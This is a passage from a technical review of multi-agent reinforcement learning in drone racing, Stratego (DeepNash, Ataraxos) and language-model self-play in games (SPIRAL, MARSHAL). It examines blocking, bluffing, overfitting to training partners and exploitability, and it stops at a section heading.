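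They then raced the four policies against each other in 50 three-lap races per pairing on each track. The policy with the sparse reward and a training rival won 91.17% of its races on average. It won all 50 against the solo dense policy on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track, so its advantage didn't depend on obstacles. Its lowest win rates were 62% against the other sparse policy and 66% against the dense policy with a training rival, both on the figure of eight.

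The dense-reward policy trained against a rival often lost more races than the one trained alone, which Pasumarti and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of balancing progress against overtaking. Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with one-tenth-scale cars in *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Their early agents, which received an extra reward for overtaking, drove badly whenever no car was directly in front of them. The team removed that reward, kept the one for progress, and trained the agent among four scripted cars. On a real track, it overtook successfully in 87% of attempts, compared with 56% for an agent that had trained alone. However, it could drive twice as fast as the cars it was passing, so the test provides little evidence about how it would perform against an evenly matched rival that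 tries to stay in front.

A dense reward for position works in some conditions. Cihlar, Šiktar and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation*, rewarded a model car at every step for being ahead, and it overtook a real opponent several times in a corridor about as wide as its training track. The car couldn't adapt to a smaller, looped track. Given these results and Sophy's, sparse rewards are probably not better for racing in general, but they clearly are when the route to the next gate first leads away from it.

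### Slowing down, and one block at a gate

On the complex track, the trained drone flew more slowly once its rival had crashed, averaging 5.3 metres a second compared with 5.9 in a contested race. The difference was larger at the last gate, which it passed at 5.4 metres a second instead of 8.3. Pasumarti and colleagues describe this behaviour as risk-averse. Once the rival is out, the drone earns the leader's points at every gate as long as it keeps flying, so it has little reason to risk a crash.

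The slowdown shows that the policy responds to its opponent, since a drone that simply flew the fastest route would not have slowed down. It doesn't show that the policy predicts what the opponent will do. The policy receives the opponent's position and velocity at every step, so a simple rule such as "fly more carefully if the other drone has stopped moving" would give the same result. An opponent that was still flying but far behind would have been a harder test, because the drone would have had to judge whether the opponent could still catch up.

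The evidence for blocking is one manoeuvre from a real race between two of these drones. As they approached a gate, the leader was only slightly ahead. The leader swung wide, which forced the follower to the outside, and the follower hit the gate's frame. The researchers contrast this with a flight in which the opponent had already crashed and the drone took a visibly safer path through the gate.

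The manoeuvre fits the reward well. A leader that loses its place just before a gate gets 5 points for that gate instead of 10, and may also lose the 50 for the lap. If the follower crashes, the leader can collect all of these points unopposed. But a drone flies faster in a contested race, and a faster drone tends to turn wider, so the leader might have swung out at that gate even if the follower had been on the other side of it. The comparison flight can't rule this out because it had no live rival. Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with the same problem in soccer by staging the situation repeatedly and moving the opponent. Pasumarti and colleagues staged no such test and don't count how often their drones blocked or how often a block worked.

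The team flew only a few real races, three for each pairing on the figure of eight and three more on the complex track against the solo dense policy. Their own policy won two of the races on the complex track and drew the third. The drones' average speeds in simulation and in reality differed by 0.43 metres a second for their policy and 0.76 for the solo dense policy, and theirs also crashed less. They suspect that a competing drone makes training conditions more varied, which helps prepare a policy for the real world, but they leave this for later work.

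### Crashing because of a poor opponent

On the real figure-of-eight track, the policy with the best record in simulation did no better overall than the solo dense policy, although it did better when the two raced each other. Its overall result suffered because it drew all three races against the weakest opponent in the group, the dense policy that had trained with a rival. In a draw, both drones crashed.

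The weak policy had transferred badly to the real drones and flew erratically. In two of the three races, the stronger drone had a clear lead when it crashed. In the other race, the two drones crashed at the start as both rushed into the central gate. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that the weak drone's behaviour put their policy out of distribution, in situations unlike those it had trained on.

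A crash is easy to explain at a crowded gate, but less so when the drone has a clear lead and could ignore the rival behind it. This policy never ignores the rival, because the rival's position and velocity feed into the same network that controls the drone's own flight. In training, the rival nearly always flew like a competent racer, and the network's commands were tuned to the positions and velocities that produced. Unfamiliar inputs can change the commands even when the rival has no bearing on the race.

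The leading drone has the same weakness as the simulated runner that fell over when a blocker writhed on the ground, but nobody trained the rival drone to cause crashes. It caused them because it flew badly. The runner's blindfold test would be easy to repeat here by giving the leading drone a fixed, ordinary position for its rival and checking whether the leading drone still crashes.

### A league of opponents

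Pasumarti's drones had trained with only one partner, which was learning at the same time. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a much more varied set of opponents and raced up to four real drones at once. Their drones weigh 220 grams and reached 22 metres a second on a 75-metre track with seven gates, so collisions were far more serious.

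The method is a form of league training, which came from work on the video game StarCraft II. One drone learns while the others in its race follow frozen policies. With a probability of 75%, the opponents are earlier versions of the learner. The system saves a version every 100 rounds of training and picks newer ones more often. By the end, almost three quarters of its picks come from the newer half of the saved versions. Otherwise, the opponents come from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four of those were trained alone for speed and can't see other drones. The other sixteen were saved at various stages from four drones that trained together.

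A beginner in a crowded race would crash before it learned much, so Geles and colleagues used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. At first, the gates are twice their normal size, and the other drones are invisible and the learner can fly through them. Later, the gates shrink and the other drones become visible and solid. Early races start mostly from points around the track, while later ones start mostly from the starting line, where the drones are closest together.

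The policy has a memory, and it receives the relative position and velocity of each competitor. An attention encoder in the network condenses these into a fixed-size summary, so the same policy works with any number of opponents, listed in any order. A version without the encoder crashed into gates more often than into other drones.

The reward is dense. At each step, the learner earns the distance it has moved toward the next gate, plus a small amount for its current rank, and loses a little for fast rotation. A *proximity* term also penalises it for being within 20 centimetres of another drone. The penalty is

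(0.01·v + 1)·exp(−7·(d − 0.1)/0.1),

where v is the drone's speed in metres a second and d is the distance to the nearest opponent in metres. At 10 centimetres, the simulator counts a collision. For a drone flying at 15 metres a second, which earns 0.3 points a step for progress, the penalty is about 0.03 at a distance of 15 centimetres and 0.57 at 11 centimetres. It is therefore negligible until the drones almost touch.

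A collision costs a further point or so and usually ends the race for that drone. That second part is much more expensive. With the discount factor of 0.985 that Geles and colleagues used, the progress a drone can expect from the rest of the race is worth about

0.3 / (1 − 0.985) = 20 points.

This gives a drone a strong reason to avoid collisions even without the proximity term. But the team found that increasing the weight on speed in the collision and proximity penalties made the drones safer and slower, while reducing it made them faster and more reckless.

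### Overfitting to training partners

Geles and colleagues compared their league with several other ways of training in 64,000 simulated races of four drones. They took four versions of each kind of policy, drew 1,000 line-ups from them, and ran each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. Policies trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most of their races. Policies trained only against their own past versions finished about 80% and averaged 5.06 seconds. League-trained policies had the highest completion rate and averaged 4.96 seconds, only 0.03 seconds slower than the policies trained alone.

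The solo policies still won the largest share of races. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that if only first place counts, flying at full speed may be the better strategy, even with frequent crashes. The advantage of the league is that its policies finish consistently.

This comparison somewhat favours the league. Its policies had trained against drones that had learned alone and drones that had learned together, and then faced more of both kinds in the test, whereas policies trained only against themselves had never met either kind. A league is meant to provide such exposure, but the result shows only that it prepares a policy for the kinds of opponent it includes, not for every kind.

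In a second set of races, one to eight copies of the same policy flew on the track. On average, league-trained drones crashed 23.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for drones that had trained alone. The latter all chose the same line, so in a race of four they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

Drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly when they raced. Each had settled on its own line around the track, and these lines kept them apart. When Geles and colleagues instead raced copies of one of these drones against each other, average race completion fell to about 60%.

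The original four drones avoided one another mostly because each could rely on the others to be somewhere else, though anyone who watched only those four would have thought they had learned to avoid collisions in general. They could see their opponents throughout, but had seldom needed to respond to one that took their own line. This is *overfitting to training partners*. Training an agent against old copies of itself reduces the problem, because those copies tend to take the same line as the agent.

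Sophy's designers had the same problem with cars. Human drivers sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier for a corner than Sophy would. A Sophy that had raced only against copies of itself would not expect this and would hit the car in front. Wurman and colleagues therefore added agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers to its training opponents. They had to balance this mixture, because Sophy became too aggressive when it trained against the built-in drivers alone and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

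The league policy has limits too. It completed an average of about 90% of the race with four drones, the number it had trained with, but 56% with eight.

### Racing a human champion

Geles and colleagues also raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss drone racing champion. When he and the policy each flew alone, both finished every trial. His best time for three laps from the start was 17.1 seconds, compared with 16.1 for the policy. In five races against one drone, he completed 53% of the distance on average before crashing, while the drone finished every race. In four races against three drones, he averaged 58% and they averaged 92%. He placed ahead of a drone in only one race, when two of them collided and he came second.

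Schaepper was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, and he often hit a gate or lost control as a result. He said afterwards that falling behind early pushes a pilot to take such risks. Geles and colleagues contrast this with their policy, which kept the same margins whether it was leading or trailing. However, the policy had a considerable advantage because a motion-capture system gave it every drone's position and velocity, while Schaepper flew by the view from his drone's camera.

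The researchers conclude that their training produces safer interaction with humans, but nine races in which the human was mostly behind are weak evidence for that. They argue that in earlier contests between one drone and one pilot, the danger of collision practically vanished once the drone took the lead. The same applies to much of their own contest, where the policy seldom had a human in front of it.

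### Looking for a block in the league races

In their introduction, Geles and colleagues write that their agents learn "to block opponents, yield when overtaking is unsafe", and allow for the disturbed air behind other drones. In their results, they report overtaking, collision avoidance and a response to disturbed air, but give no example or count of blocks.

Their most direct evidence of anticipation is a set of value maps like those for the soccer robots. The maps show how the value changes with the overtaking drone's position at four moments in a real overtaking manoeuvre. Values were low around the opponents and ahead of them along the paths they were about to fly. Geles and colleagues conclude that the drones reason about future collisions and don't just respond to an opponent that is already close.

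The maps are evidence of anticipation in the sense of predicting motion, because a critic that used only distance would have rated the space behind an opponent as badly as the space in front. But the critic receives each opponent's velocity as an input, so it could produce these maps just by extending the opponent's current movement by a fraction of a second. The maps don't show that it distinguishes between two opponents that are moving identically but about to do different things. The critic also doesn't choose the agent's actions, as was true in soccer.

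The maps are also evidence against blocking. To block a rival, a drone has to be in the space the rival is about to enter, but the racing critic gives low values to positions there, so a drone that followed it would stay out of the rival's way. The soccer robots' critic, by contrast, gave high values to positions in the path of the shot when the opponent had the ball. The racing maps cover only four moments from an overtaking manoeuvre, though. Geles and colleagues don't show a map for a leader with a rival close behind, which might look different.

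The drones' response to disturbed air fits the same pattern. The team had two drones fly in circles, with the upper drone half a metre above the lower one, so that its propellers pushed air down onto the lower drone. The upper drone couldn't see the lower one. Lower drones that had trained with a simulation of this effect sped up and moved ahead of the disturbed air, even if they started half a second behind. Those that had trained without it fell back.

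Schaepper's comments suggest that the drones may have obstructed him anyway. He found it hard to anticipate several opponents flying close together and plan a way past them. A tight group of drones, each following the fastest line and avoiding the others, can be very hard to overtake even if none is trying to block.

### Why one learned to obstruct and the other to keep clear

The rewards differ most in how much they pay for being ahead:

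| | Pasumarti and colleagues | Geles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of reward | Passing gates and completing laps first | Distance covered |
| Advantage of leading | 110 points a lap, against 30 for the follower | At most 0.38 points a second, on top of about 15 for progress |
| Opponents in training | One partner learning at the same time | Past versions and 20 fixed policies |
| Drones per race in training | Two | Four |
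| Evidence of blocking | One real manoeuvre | None in the results |

In a four-drone race, the league drone gets 0.5 points a second for being first and 0.125 for being last. At 15 metres a second, it also gets 15 points a second for progress. A leader that slowed down by more than about 2.5% to block the other three would therefore lose reward, even if all three would otherwise have passed it. Keeping the lead afterwards would not make up for a brief slowdown either, because with this discount factor a reward two seconds away counts only 22% as much as one now. Apart from discounting, Pasumarti's drones lose nothing by slowing down as long as they stay in front.

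Given these figures, the league drones are unlikely to have learned to give up speed in order to block, though they might still close a gap when doing so barely slows them. The passing reward for the cars in Gran Turismo lies between the two. It rewards speed but also penalizes losing ground to a rival, and Wurman and colleagues reported blocking.

The opponents probably contributed as well. Blocking works only on a rival that gives way to avoid a collision. One-fifth of the policies in the league's pool can't see other drones and will hit a drone that moves across in front of them. A learner that can't tell which kind of opponent is behind it has good reason to stay out of the way of all of them. Pasumarti's drones didn't have this problem, because their partner could always see them and was also learning to avoid crashes. Blocking in a four-drone race also helps the other rivals, because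 a leader that goes wide to stop one drone opens the way for the other two.

Nobody has separated these explanations by training a policy with one study's reward and the other's opponents. Pasumarti's dense policy with a training rival comes closest. It combined a progress reward with a bonus for overtaking, and it raced badly. The arithmetic suggests that the reward is the larger influence, because it would discourage the league drones from blocking that loses them reward overall, whatever opponents they met. The opponent matters more for Pasumarti's drones, because their reward makes blocking worthwhile against a rival that gives way and their policy had practised with only one partner.

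## Stratego: anticipating an opponent whose pieces are hidden

The racing drones received each rival's exact position and velocity. In Stratego, a two-player board game that resembles military chess, players can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. To block an attack, a player must first judge which pieces could carry one out. Two programs, DeepNash in 2022 and Ataraxos in 2025, learned through self-play to play the game well and to bluff.

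### What a move gives away

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board. They then take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and removes the lower-ranked one, or both if they are equal. The Marshal ranks highest at 10, followed by the General at 9 and two Colonels at 8, down to eight Scouts at 2 and one Spy at 1. The Spy beats the Marshal, but only when the Spy attacks. Each of the six Bombs defeats every attacker except a Miner. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game.

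Some moves give certain information about a piece's type. Bombs and Flags can't move, so a piece that moves is neither, and only a Scout can cross several squares at once. Most of the evidence is less certain. A piece that runs from a Colonel is probably weaker than a Colonel, and a piece that chases one is probably stronger, unless its owner is bluffing.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10³³ possible configurations of the pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. That is too many for a Stratego program to consider them all, as poker programs could with an opponent's possible hands. Sokota and colleagues also point out that a move's value depends on what each player would have done with different pieces, because that determines how much the moves so far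 reveal about their pieces.

### DeepNash: no search and no explicit guesses

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent the team built at DeepMind. DeepNash learned from self-play with an algorithm that steers its policy toward a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't search through possible future moves. It also doesn't explicitly estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, because the team thought such estimates would be ineffective early in a game, when there is little information to base them on.

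DeepNash varies its starting arrangements and randomises between moves that seem equally good, which makes it harder for an opponent to learn its habits. It also gives up pieces for information. In one game against a human, it lost a Major and a Colonel early on, but its attacks revealed the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors. Although DeepNash was well behind on pieces, its value function estimated a 70% chance of winning, and it won.

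In another game, DeepNash used a Scout to chase a Colonel that it had already identified. DeepNash had lost its General, so its human opponent decided that the pursuer was probably the Marshal and tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy. The bluff worked because this was a sensible inference. The opponent lost the Spy, while DeepNash had risked only a Scout.

The developers picked these games as examples, so the games don't show how often such tactics succeed. Overall, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on the Gravon website, which placed it among the site's top three players of all time. Sokota and colleagues argue that most strong players had left Gravon by then. They add that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

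*Stratego Master*, a newsletter summary of the work, asks whether DeepNash could have developed a theory of mind, the ability to represent what somebody else believes or wants. A policy can learn to bluff without representing anyone's beliefs, so DeepNash's bluffs are not good evidence that it has a theory of mind.

### How often a Scout should pretend to be a Marshal

Suppose that Red has an unidentified piece near Blue's Colonel. It is a Marshal one time in five and a Scout otherwise. Red can advance it or hold it back. If it advances, Blue can retreat or attack it with the Colonel. These are Red's gains, which are also Blue's losses:

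| | Blue retreats | Blue attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Red's Marshal advances | +1 | +4 |
| Red's Scout advances | +1 | −2 |
| Red holds the piece back | 0 | 0 |

The Marshal should always advance, because it gains either way. If Scouts never advanced, Blue would know that every advancing piece was a Marshal and would always retreat. Red would then average 0.2 points a game. If Scouts always advanced, Blue would do best to attack every time, and Red would average

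0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8.

Now let Scouts advance with probability x. If Blue always retreats, Red averages 0.2 + 0.8x. If Blue always attacks, Red averages 0.8 − 1.6x. Blue will choose whichever is lower, so Red does best when the two are equal:

0.2 + 0.8x = 0.8 − 1.6x, which gives x = 1/4.

Red should therefore bluff with a quarter of its Scouts. It then averages 0.4 points whatever Blue does, twice what it would average without bluffing. Blue should attack one advancing piece in three. A bluffing Scout then gains 1 point two-thirds of the time and loses 2 points one-third of the time, so bluffing averages zero, the same as holding back.

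Agents can learn this rate through self-play, from the results alone. If Scouts never advance, Blue learns to retreat. A Scout that happens to advance then earns 1 point instead of 0, so training makes advancing more likely. Once more than a quarter of Scouts advance, Blue does better by attacking. Scouts that advance then start to lose points, so training makes advancing less likely. The rate can swing back and forth, as the penalty-takers' choices did, but with suitable damping it settles near a quarter.

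To bluff with a Scout, the trained policy needs only a probability of moving it forward in a given position. It doesn't need to represent what Blue believes or aim to make Blue believe something false. DeepNash may still have learned to represent Blue's beliefs, but its bluffs are not evidence that it did.

Blue can't interpret a move without knowing how Red plays. In the same example, the piece has a 20% chance of being the Marshal before it advances. If Red bluffs with a quarter of its Scouts, the advance raises that chance to 50%. The chance would rise to 100% if Red never bluffed, and stay at 20% if Red advanced every Scout.

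### Ataraxos: self-play first, beliefs afterwards

Ataraxos has three networks. One arranges the pieces before the game, one chooses the moves, and one estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained the first two together through self-play, without human games. A win counted as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

The main difficulty was to prevent the two sides from chasing each other's latest strategy in circles. The team added a penalty that grows as the move policy departs from a simple random player, which picks any movable piece and then any legal move for it. The weight on this penalty is

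0.05 / n^0.3,

where n is the number of training rounds so far. It fell from 0.05 at the start to about 0.002 after roughly 42,000 rounds. The size of each update to the network also shrank as Ataraxos improved. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the policy improved at first but then lost its randomness, which left it with little capacity to learn more and often made it easy to exploit. In the small example above, this would be like a Red whose Scouts had settled on always or never advancing.

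To check for progress, they played 22 saved versions of the program against each other, with 2,000 games for most pairs. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, so the program was improving rather than just cycling through the same strategies.

The self-play run covered 163 million games and took one week on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor used for AI. Sokota and colleagues then trained the belief network for four days on four H100s. They used new games between trained copies of Ataraxos, and the network learned to predict one player's hidden pieces from what the other player could see. The simulator had a record of what those pieces were, so the network learned from the correct answers and not from the result of the game.

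The two runs together would cost less than $8,000 at the rental prices the team used. The team estimates that training DeepNash would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on one DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long it took. The savings came partly from a simulator that handles about 10 million moves a second on one processor. The team also trained the move network only on moves whose outcomes differed most from the predicted outcomes, which made each round about 2.5 times as fast. The $8,000 doesn't include the experiments that led up to the final training run.

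### Looking ahead through sampled positions

Ataraxos uses the belief network only when it plays a real game. Before each move, it takes these steps:

1. It draws a set of possible identities for the hidden pieces from the belief network. The size of the set is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 50 legal moves it considers about 20 possibilities.
2. It tries every legal move in each of these possible positions. The move network then plays both sides until 40 moves have passed.
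3. It averages the move network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each candidate move.
4. It raises the probability of moves with higher values and picks the next move at random from the new probabilities.

The last step adjusts the move probabilities gently enough to preserve some bluffing. Estimated values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the move network gives equal probability to two moves with the same piece, and the search values one of them 0.05 higher, Ataraxos becomes about ten times as likely to choose that move as the other. With a gap of 0.01, it becomes about 1.6 times as likely.

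Ataraxos anticipates its opponent much more literally than the agents in the earlier cases, because it explicitly simulates what the opponent might do. The hiders could lock up ramps and the soccer robot could cover its goal without forecasting anything. Ataraxos samples so few of the enormous number of possibilities that it depends heavily on its belief network to pick plausible ones.

Its forecast is limited because the simulated opponent is always Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues tested what happens when the search relies too much on this forecast. The move network alone had a chess-style rating of 2,095, and the normal search raised it to 2,218. When they removed the term that keeps the search close to the move network's original choices, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating without search. The search was exploiting peculiarities of its simulated opponent that other opponents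 didn't share. The racing drones that could avoid only their training partners had a similar problem, but here it arose during the calculation of a single move.

### What the designers built and what training added

Ataraxos infers hidden pieces because its designers built a separate network to do it. They also chose much of the evidence for these inferences. For each piece on the board, Ataraxos receives a record of whether that piece has ever threatened an enemy piece, retreated from one, passed up a chance to attack or moved to protect another piece. The record includes the other piece's rank if it was known at the time. A human player would look for the same clues, so Ataraxos had some human knowledge of Stratego from the start, even though it started without human games.

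The team didn't specify how to use these clues or reward particular bluffs, sacrifices or defensive arrangements. The move network learned its tactics before the belief network existed, and DeepNash also learned to bluff without a separate belief network. Bluffing therefore doesn't require an explicit model of the hidden pieces, though such a model improves play by making search possible.

The move network probably learned some assumptions about hidden pieces, even without a network dedicated to guessing them. In one experiment, Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones, and the program became much weaker. They attribute this partly to poor arrangements and partly to the move network's bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces, which it learned by training against unrealistic arrangements.

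Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) seems to overstate the belief network's role by calling it the program's key advantage. Search added 123 rating points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of the available points against the move network alone, and the move network came from self-play. Later work on another game with hidden information also suggests that a separate belief network isn't essential. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play with a reward only for winning or losing, and their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

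The belief network also doesn't model the particular opponent. It only gives probabilities for the identity of each hidden piece. If an opponent treats a piece as valuable for many moves and the network still gives a fair chance that it is a Scout, that is because copies of Ataraxos sometimes moved Scouts that way. Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) suggests that Ataraxos may conclude from such moves that the human is trying to deceive it, but the network doesn't estimate intent.

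In the small bluffing game, equilibrium play protects Blue from an unfamiliar opponent's bluffs but doesn't take advantage of them. Suppose Red's Scouts advance half of the time instead of a quarter. An advancing piece is now a Marshal only one time in three, but a Blue that learned from equilibrium play still estimates the chance at one in two. If Blue keeps attacking one time in three, it loses 0.4 points a game, as before, so Red gains nothing from the extra bluffs. If Blue noticed the change, it could attack every time and lose nothing on average.

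### The match and the experts' comments

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran player called the best ever. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. The games lasted from 165 to 1,420 moves, and Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds per move.

At the 2025 world championship a few weeks later, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. The team could not play it against DeepNash because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer worked.

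Expert players found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. They said it used some common bluffs less often than people do but tried others that people consider far too risky. It also placed strong pieces near the front more often than people do and kept its Scouts until late in the game. When it was losing, it stalled and pestered its opponent, which some players thought rude. They also found some of its gambles arrogant.

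They also said it seemed "preternaturally lucky", with the right pieces always in the right places. The search probably explains part of this, because a move that scores well on average across many possible positions will often turn out well in the real one, and the opponent sees only the real one. These are players' impressions and don't measure how often Ataraxos bluffed or how often its bluffs worked.

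### Nobody knows how exploitable these programs are

Nobody can directly check whether DeepNash fully reached a Nash equilibrium, although DeepMind writes that its play "converges to a Nash equilibrium". At an equilibrium, its exploitability would be zero, but measuring exploitability requires estimating a best response. The team's paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that this is computationally intractable in Stratego. The training method is designed to reach an equilibrium, but the results against people and other programs show only that DeepNash is strong.

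The series against Niemeijer is the closest thing to a test of how exploitable Ataraxos is. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, he had three weeks to find and exploit a weakness, and he earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Niemeijer's single win isn't much evidence of a weakness, because Stratego involves enough chance that even a perfect player would sometimes lose.

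Still, a person has little opportunity to search for a best response in 20 games, while the humanoid attackers had 20 million training steps. A similar attack on Ataraxos would be a much harder test than any human match. Such attacks have succeeded against Go programs, which is a good reason to try one on Ataraxos, but nobody appears to have published one.

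## Language models trained against each other in board and card games

DeepNash and Ataraxos began with random moves and had to discover their tactics through play. A *language model*, by contrast, is a network first trained to predict text, and that text almost certainly includes the rules of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and plenty of advice to block an opponent who has two in a row.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) have since trained language models further through self-play. These models write out some reasoning before each move. When a model blocks an opponent, this text often includes a reason for the block, which none of the earlier agents could provide, but the stated reason may not be what produced the move.

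### The games and the rewards

| | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|
| Main starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B, which could already reason in writing |
| Training games | Noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, a trading game | Noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, Mini Hanabi |
| Held-out games | Snake, Pig Dice, Truth and Deception | Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em, Simple Hanabi |
| Training updates | 400 | 200 |

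Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, while Leduc Hold'em has six cards and two rounds. Hanabi is a cooperative game in which each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. MARSHAL's held-out games are similar to its training games but harder. SPIRAL's held-out games are less closely related to its training games and involve steering a snake, deciding when to stop rolling a die, and misleading another player in conversation.

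The same model plays both sides. On each turn it receives a description of the game and writes a response that ends with a move, and a program then updates the game. Neither SPIRAL nor MARSHAL rewards blocking. SPIRAL gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw at the end of the game. MARSHAL also rewards the result or, in Hanabi, the points scored. It adds 0.05 for a valid response, deducts 10 for an invalid one, and slightly favours short responses.

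### Credit for a block

Neither project trains a critic, so there are no value maps like those for the soccer robots and racing drones. SPIRAL instead compares each result with a running average of past results for the same game and the same seat (first or second player). This helps the model learn to defend. Late in training, the first player won 62% of SPIRAL's self-play games. In a game with that balance, the second player's average reward is about −0.25. A draw is worth 0, which is above that average, so training reinforces the second player's moves that led to the draw. If both seats shared one average, it would be 0, and a draw would provide no training signal.

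MARSHAL also keeps the seats separate, but it calculates a return for each turn k in a game of K turns:

advantage at turn k = (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K) − average return for that seat.

In Hanabi, players score throughout the game, so a late move gets no credit for points scored before it. In noughts and crosses, the result comes only on the last turn, so a vital block and a wasted move in the same game get almost the same credit. The model can learn the value of blocking only over many games, because it does better when it blocks.

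The reward depends on the move, not on whether the reasoning is true. When Liu and colleagues removed SPIRAL's separate averages, the model eventually gave only its move, without any reasoning. Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

### Results against other players

SPIRAL tested its models against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model they had not trained against. Across three games used in training and three that were not, their win rate rose from 18.7% before self-play to 59.5% after it. However, a model trained to follow instructions, without SPIRAL's self-play, won 57.6%.

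The starting model was also an unusually weak baseline. It won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a player that chose moves at random won 24.5%. At the start of training, its self-play games lasted an average of 1.7 moves, probably because so many ended with an invalid response. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning to give valid moves. Still, on a larger five-by-five board, the self-play model won 27.3% of its games, compared with 17.8% for a model trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

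Yuan and colleagues used tougher opponents. For noughts and crosses and Connect Four, these were programs that use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. More simulations make a stronger opponent. The table gives the average result when the model moved first and second, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

| Model | Noughts and crosses, 100 simulations | Noughts and crosses, 1,000 simulations | Connect Four, 10 simulations |
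|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before self-play | +0.40 / −0.63 | −0.37 / −0.69 | −0.46 / −0.91 |
| SPIRAL | +0.47 / −0.62 | −0.30 / −0.72 | −0.38 / −0.83 |
| MARSHAL, trained on noughts and crosses | +0.51 / −0.36 | −0.28 / −0.38 | −0.39 / −0.70 |
| Same, but trained against the 100-simulation program | +0.76 / −0.16 | −0.38 / −0.16 | −0.59 / −0.89 |

The second player has to do most of the blocking, and MARSHAL improved most in this role. But noughts and crosses is a draw with correct play, so a perfect defender would never average below 0. An average of −0.38 means the trained model lost at least 38% of its games as second player against the stronger program. Some of those losses may have come from invalid responses rather than missed blocks; the published figures don't separate the two.

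MARSHAL's separate return for each turn seems to have helped. Without it, the second player's result against the weaker program fell from −0.36 to −0.52. Removing the separate averages for each seat barely changed the second player's result and improved the first player's from +0.51 to +0.65, but it hurt performance at Connect Four.

The headline gains in held-out games are 28.7 percentage points in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 in Simple Hanabi, on a scale from the worst observed result to perfect play. The model that achieved them was trained on all three training games, and it still lost about half a chip per game of Leduc Hold'em to a near-equilibrium opponent. The model trained on Kuhn poker improved at that game by only about 0.04 chips per game. Players win or lose one or two chips in each game, so a difference that small could easily be luck, even over 1,000 games.

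### When the opponent never changes

The last row of the table comes from Yuan and colleagues' test of the value of self-play. They trained one model only against the 100-simulation program and concluded that it had overfitted. It did worse at Connect Four and scored much lower than the self-play model in Hanabi.

In noughts and crosses, the evidence is mixed. When the fixed-opponent model moved first, its score fell from +0.76 against its training opponent to −0.38 against the stronger program, a larger drop than the self-play model's. When it moved second, it did equally well against both programs and clearly better than the self-play model. Averaged over both seats, it scored −0.27 against the stronger program, and the self-play model scored −0.33. So it had overfitted to the game more than to the opponent, although the stronger program was a version of the training opponent and therefore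 did little to test the model against a new kind of opponent.

A second model, trained against an equilibrium player of Kuhn poker, did much worse. After training, it lost every game of noughts and crosses and Connect Four and scored zero in Hanabi. Even a random player would occasionally do better, so the model had probably stopped giving valid moves in those games. An equilibrium player is also a poor training opponent because many choices in Kuhn poker work equally well against it, just as shooting at either corner works equally well against the equilibrium keeper in the penalty game.

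Liu and colleagues also compared training against a fixed opponent with self-play. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5%. A self-play model kept winning slightly over half of its games against its own version from 16 updates earlier. They take the first model's rising win rate as a sign that it was exploiting its opponent, but the rate could also have risen because the model was getting better at the game in general.

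Neither project trained an adversary against its finished model, as Gleave's team did with the simulated runner. The results therefore show how the models perform against a few new opponents that were not trained to find their weaknesses.

### Gains in mathematics and question answering

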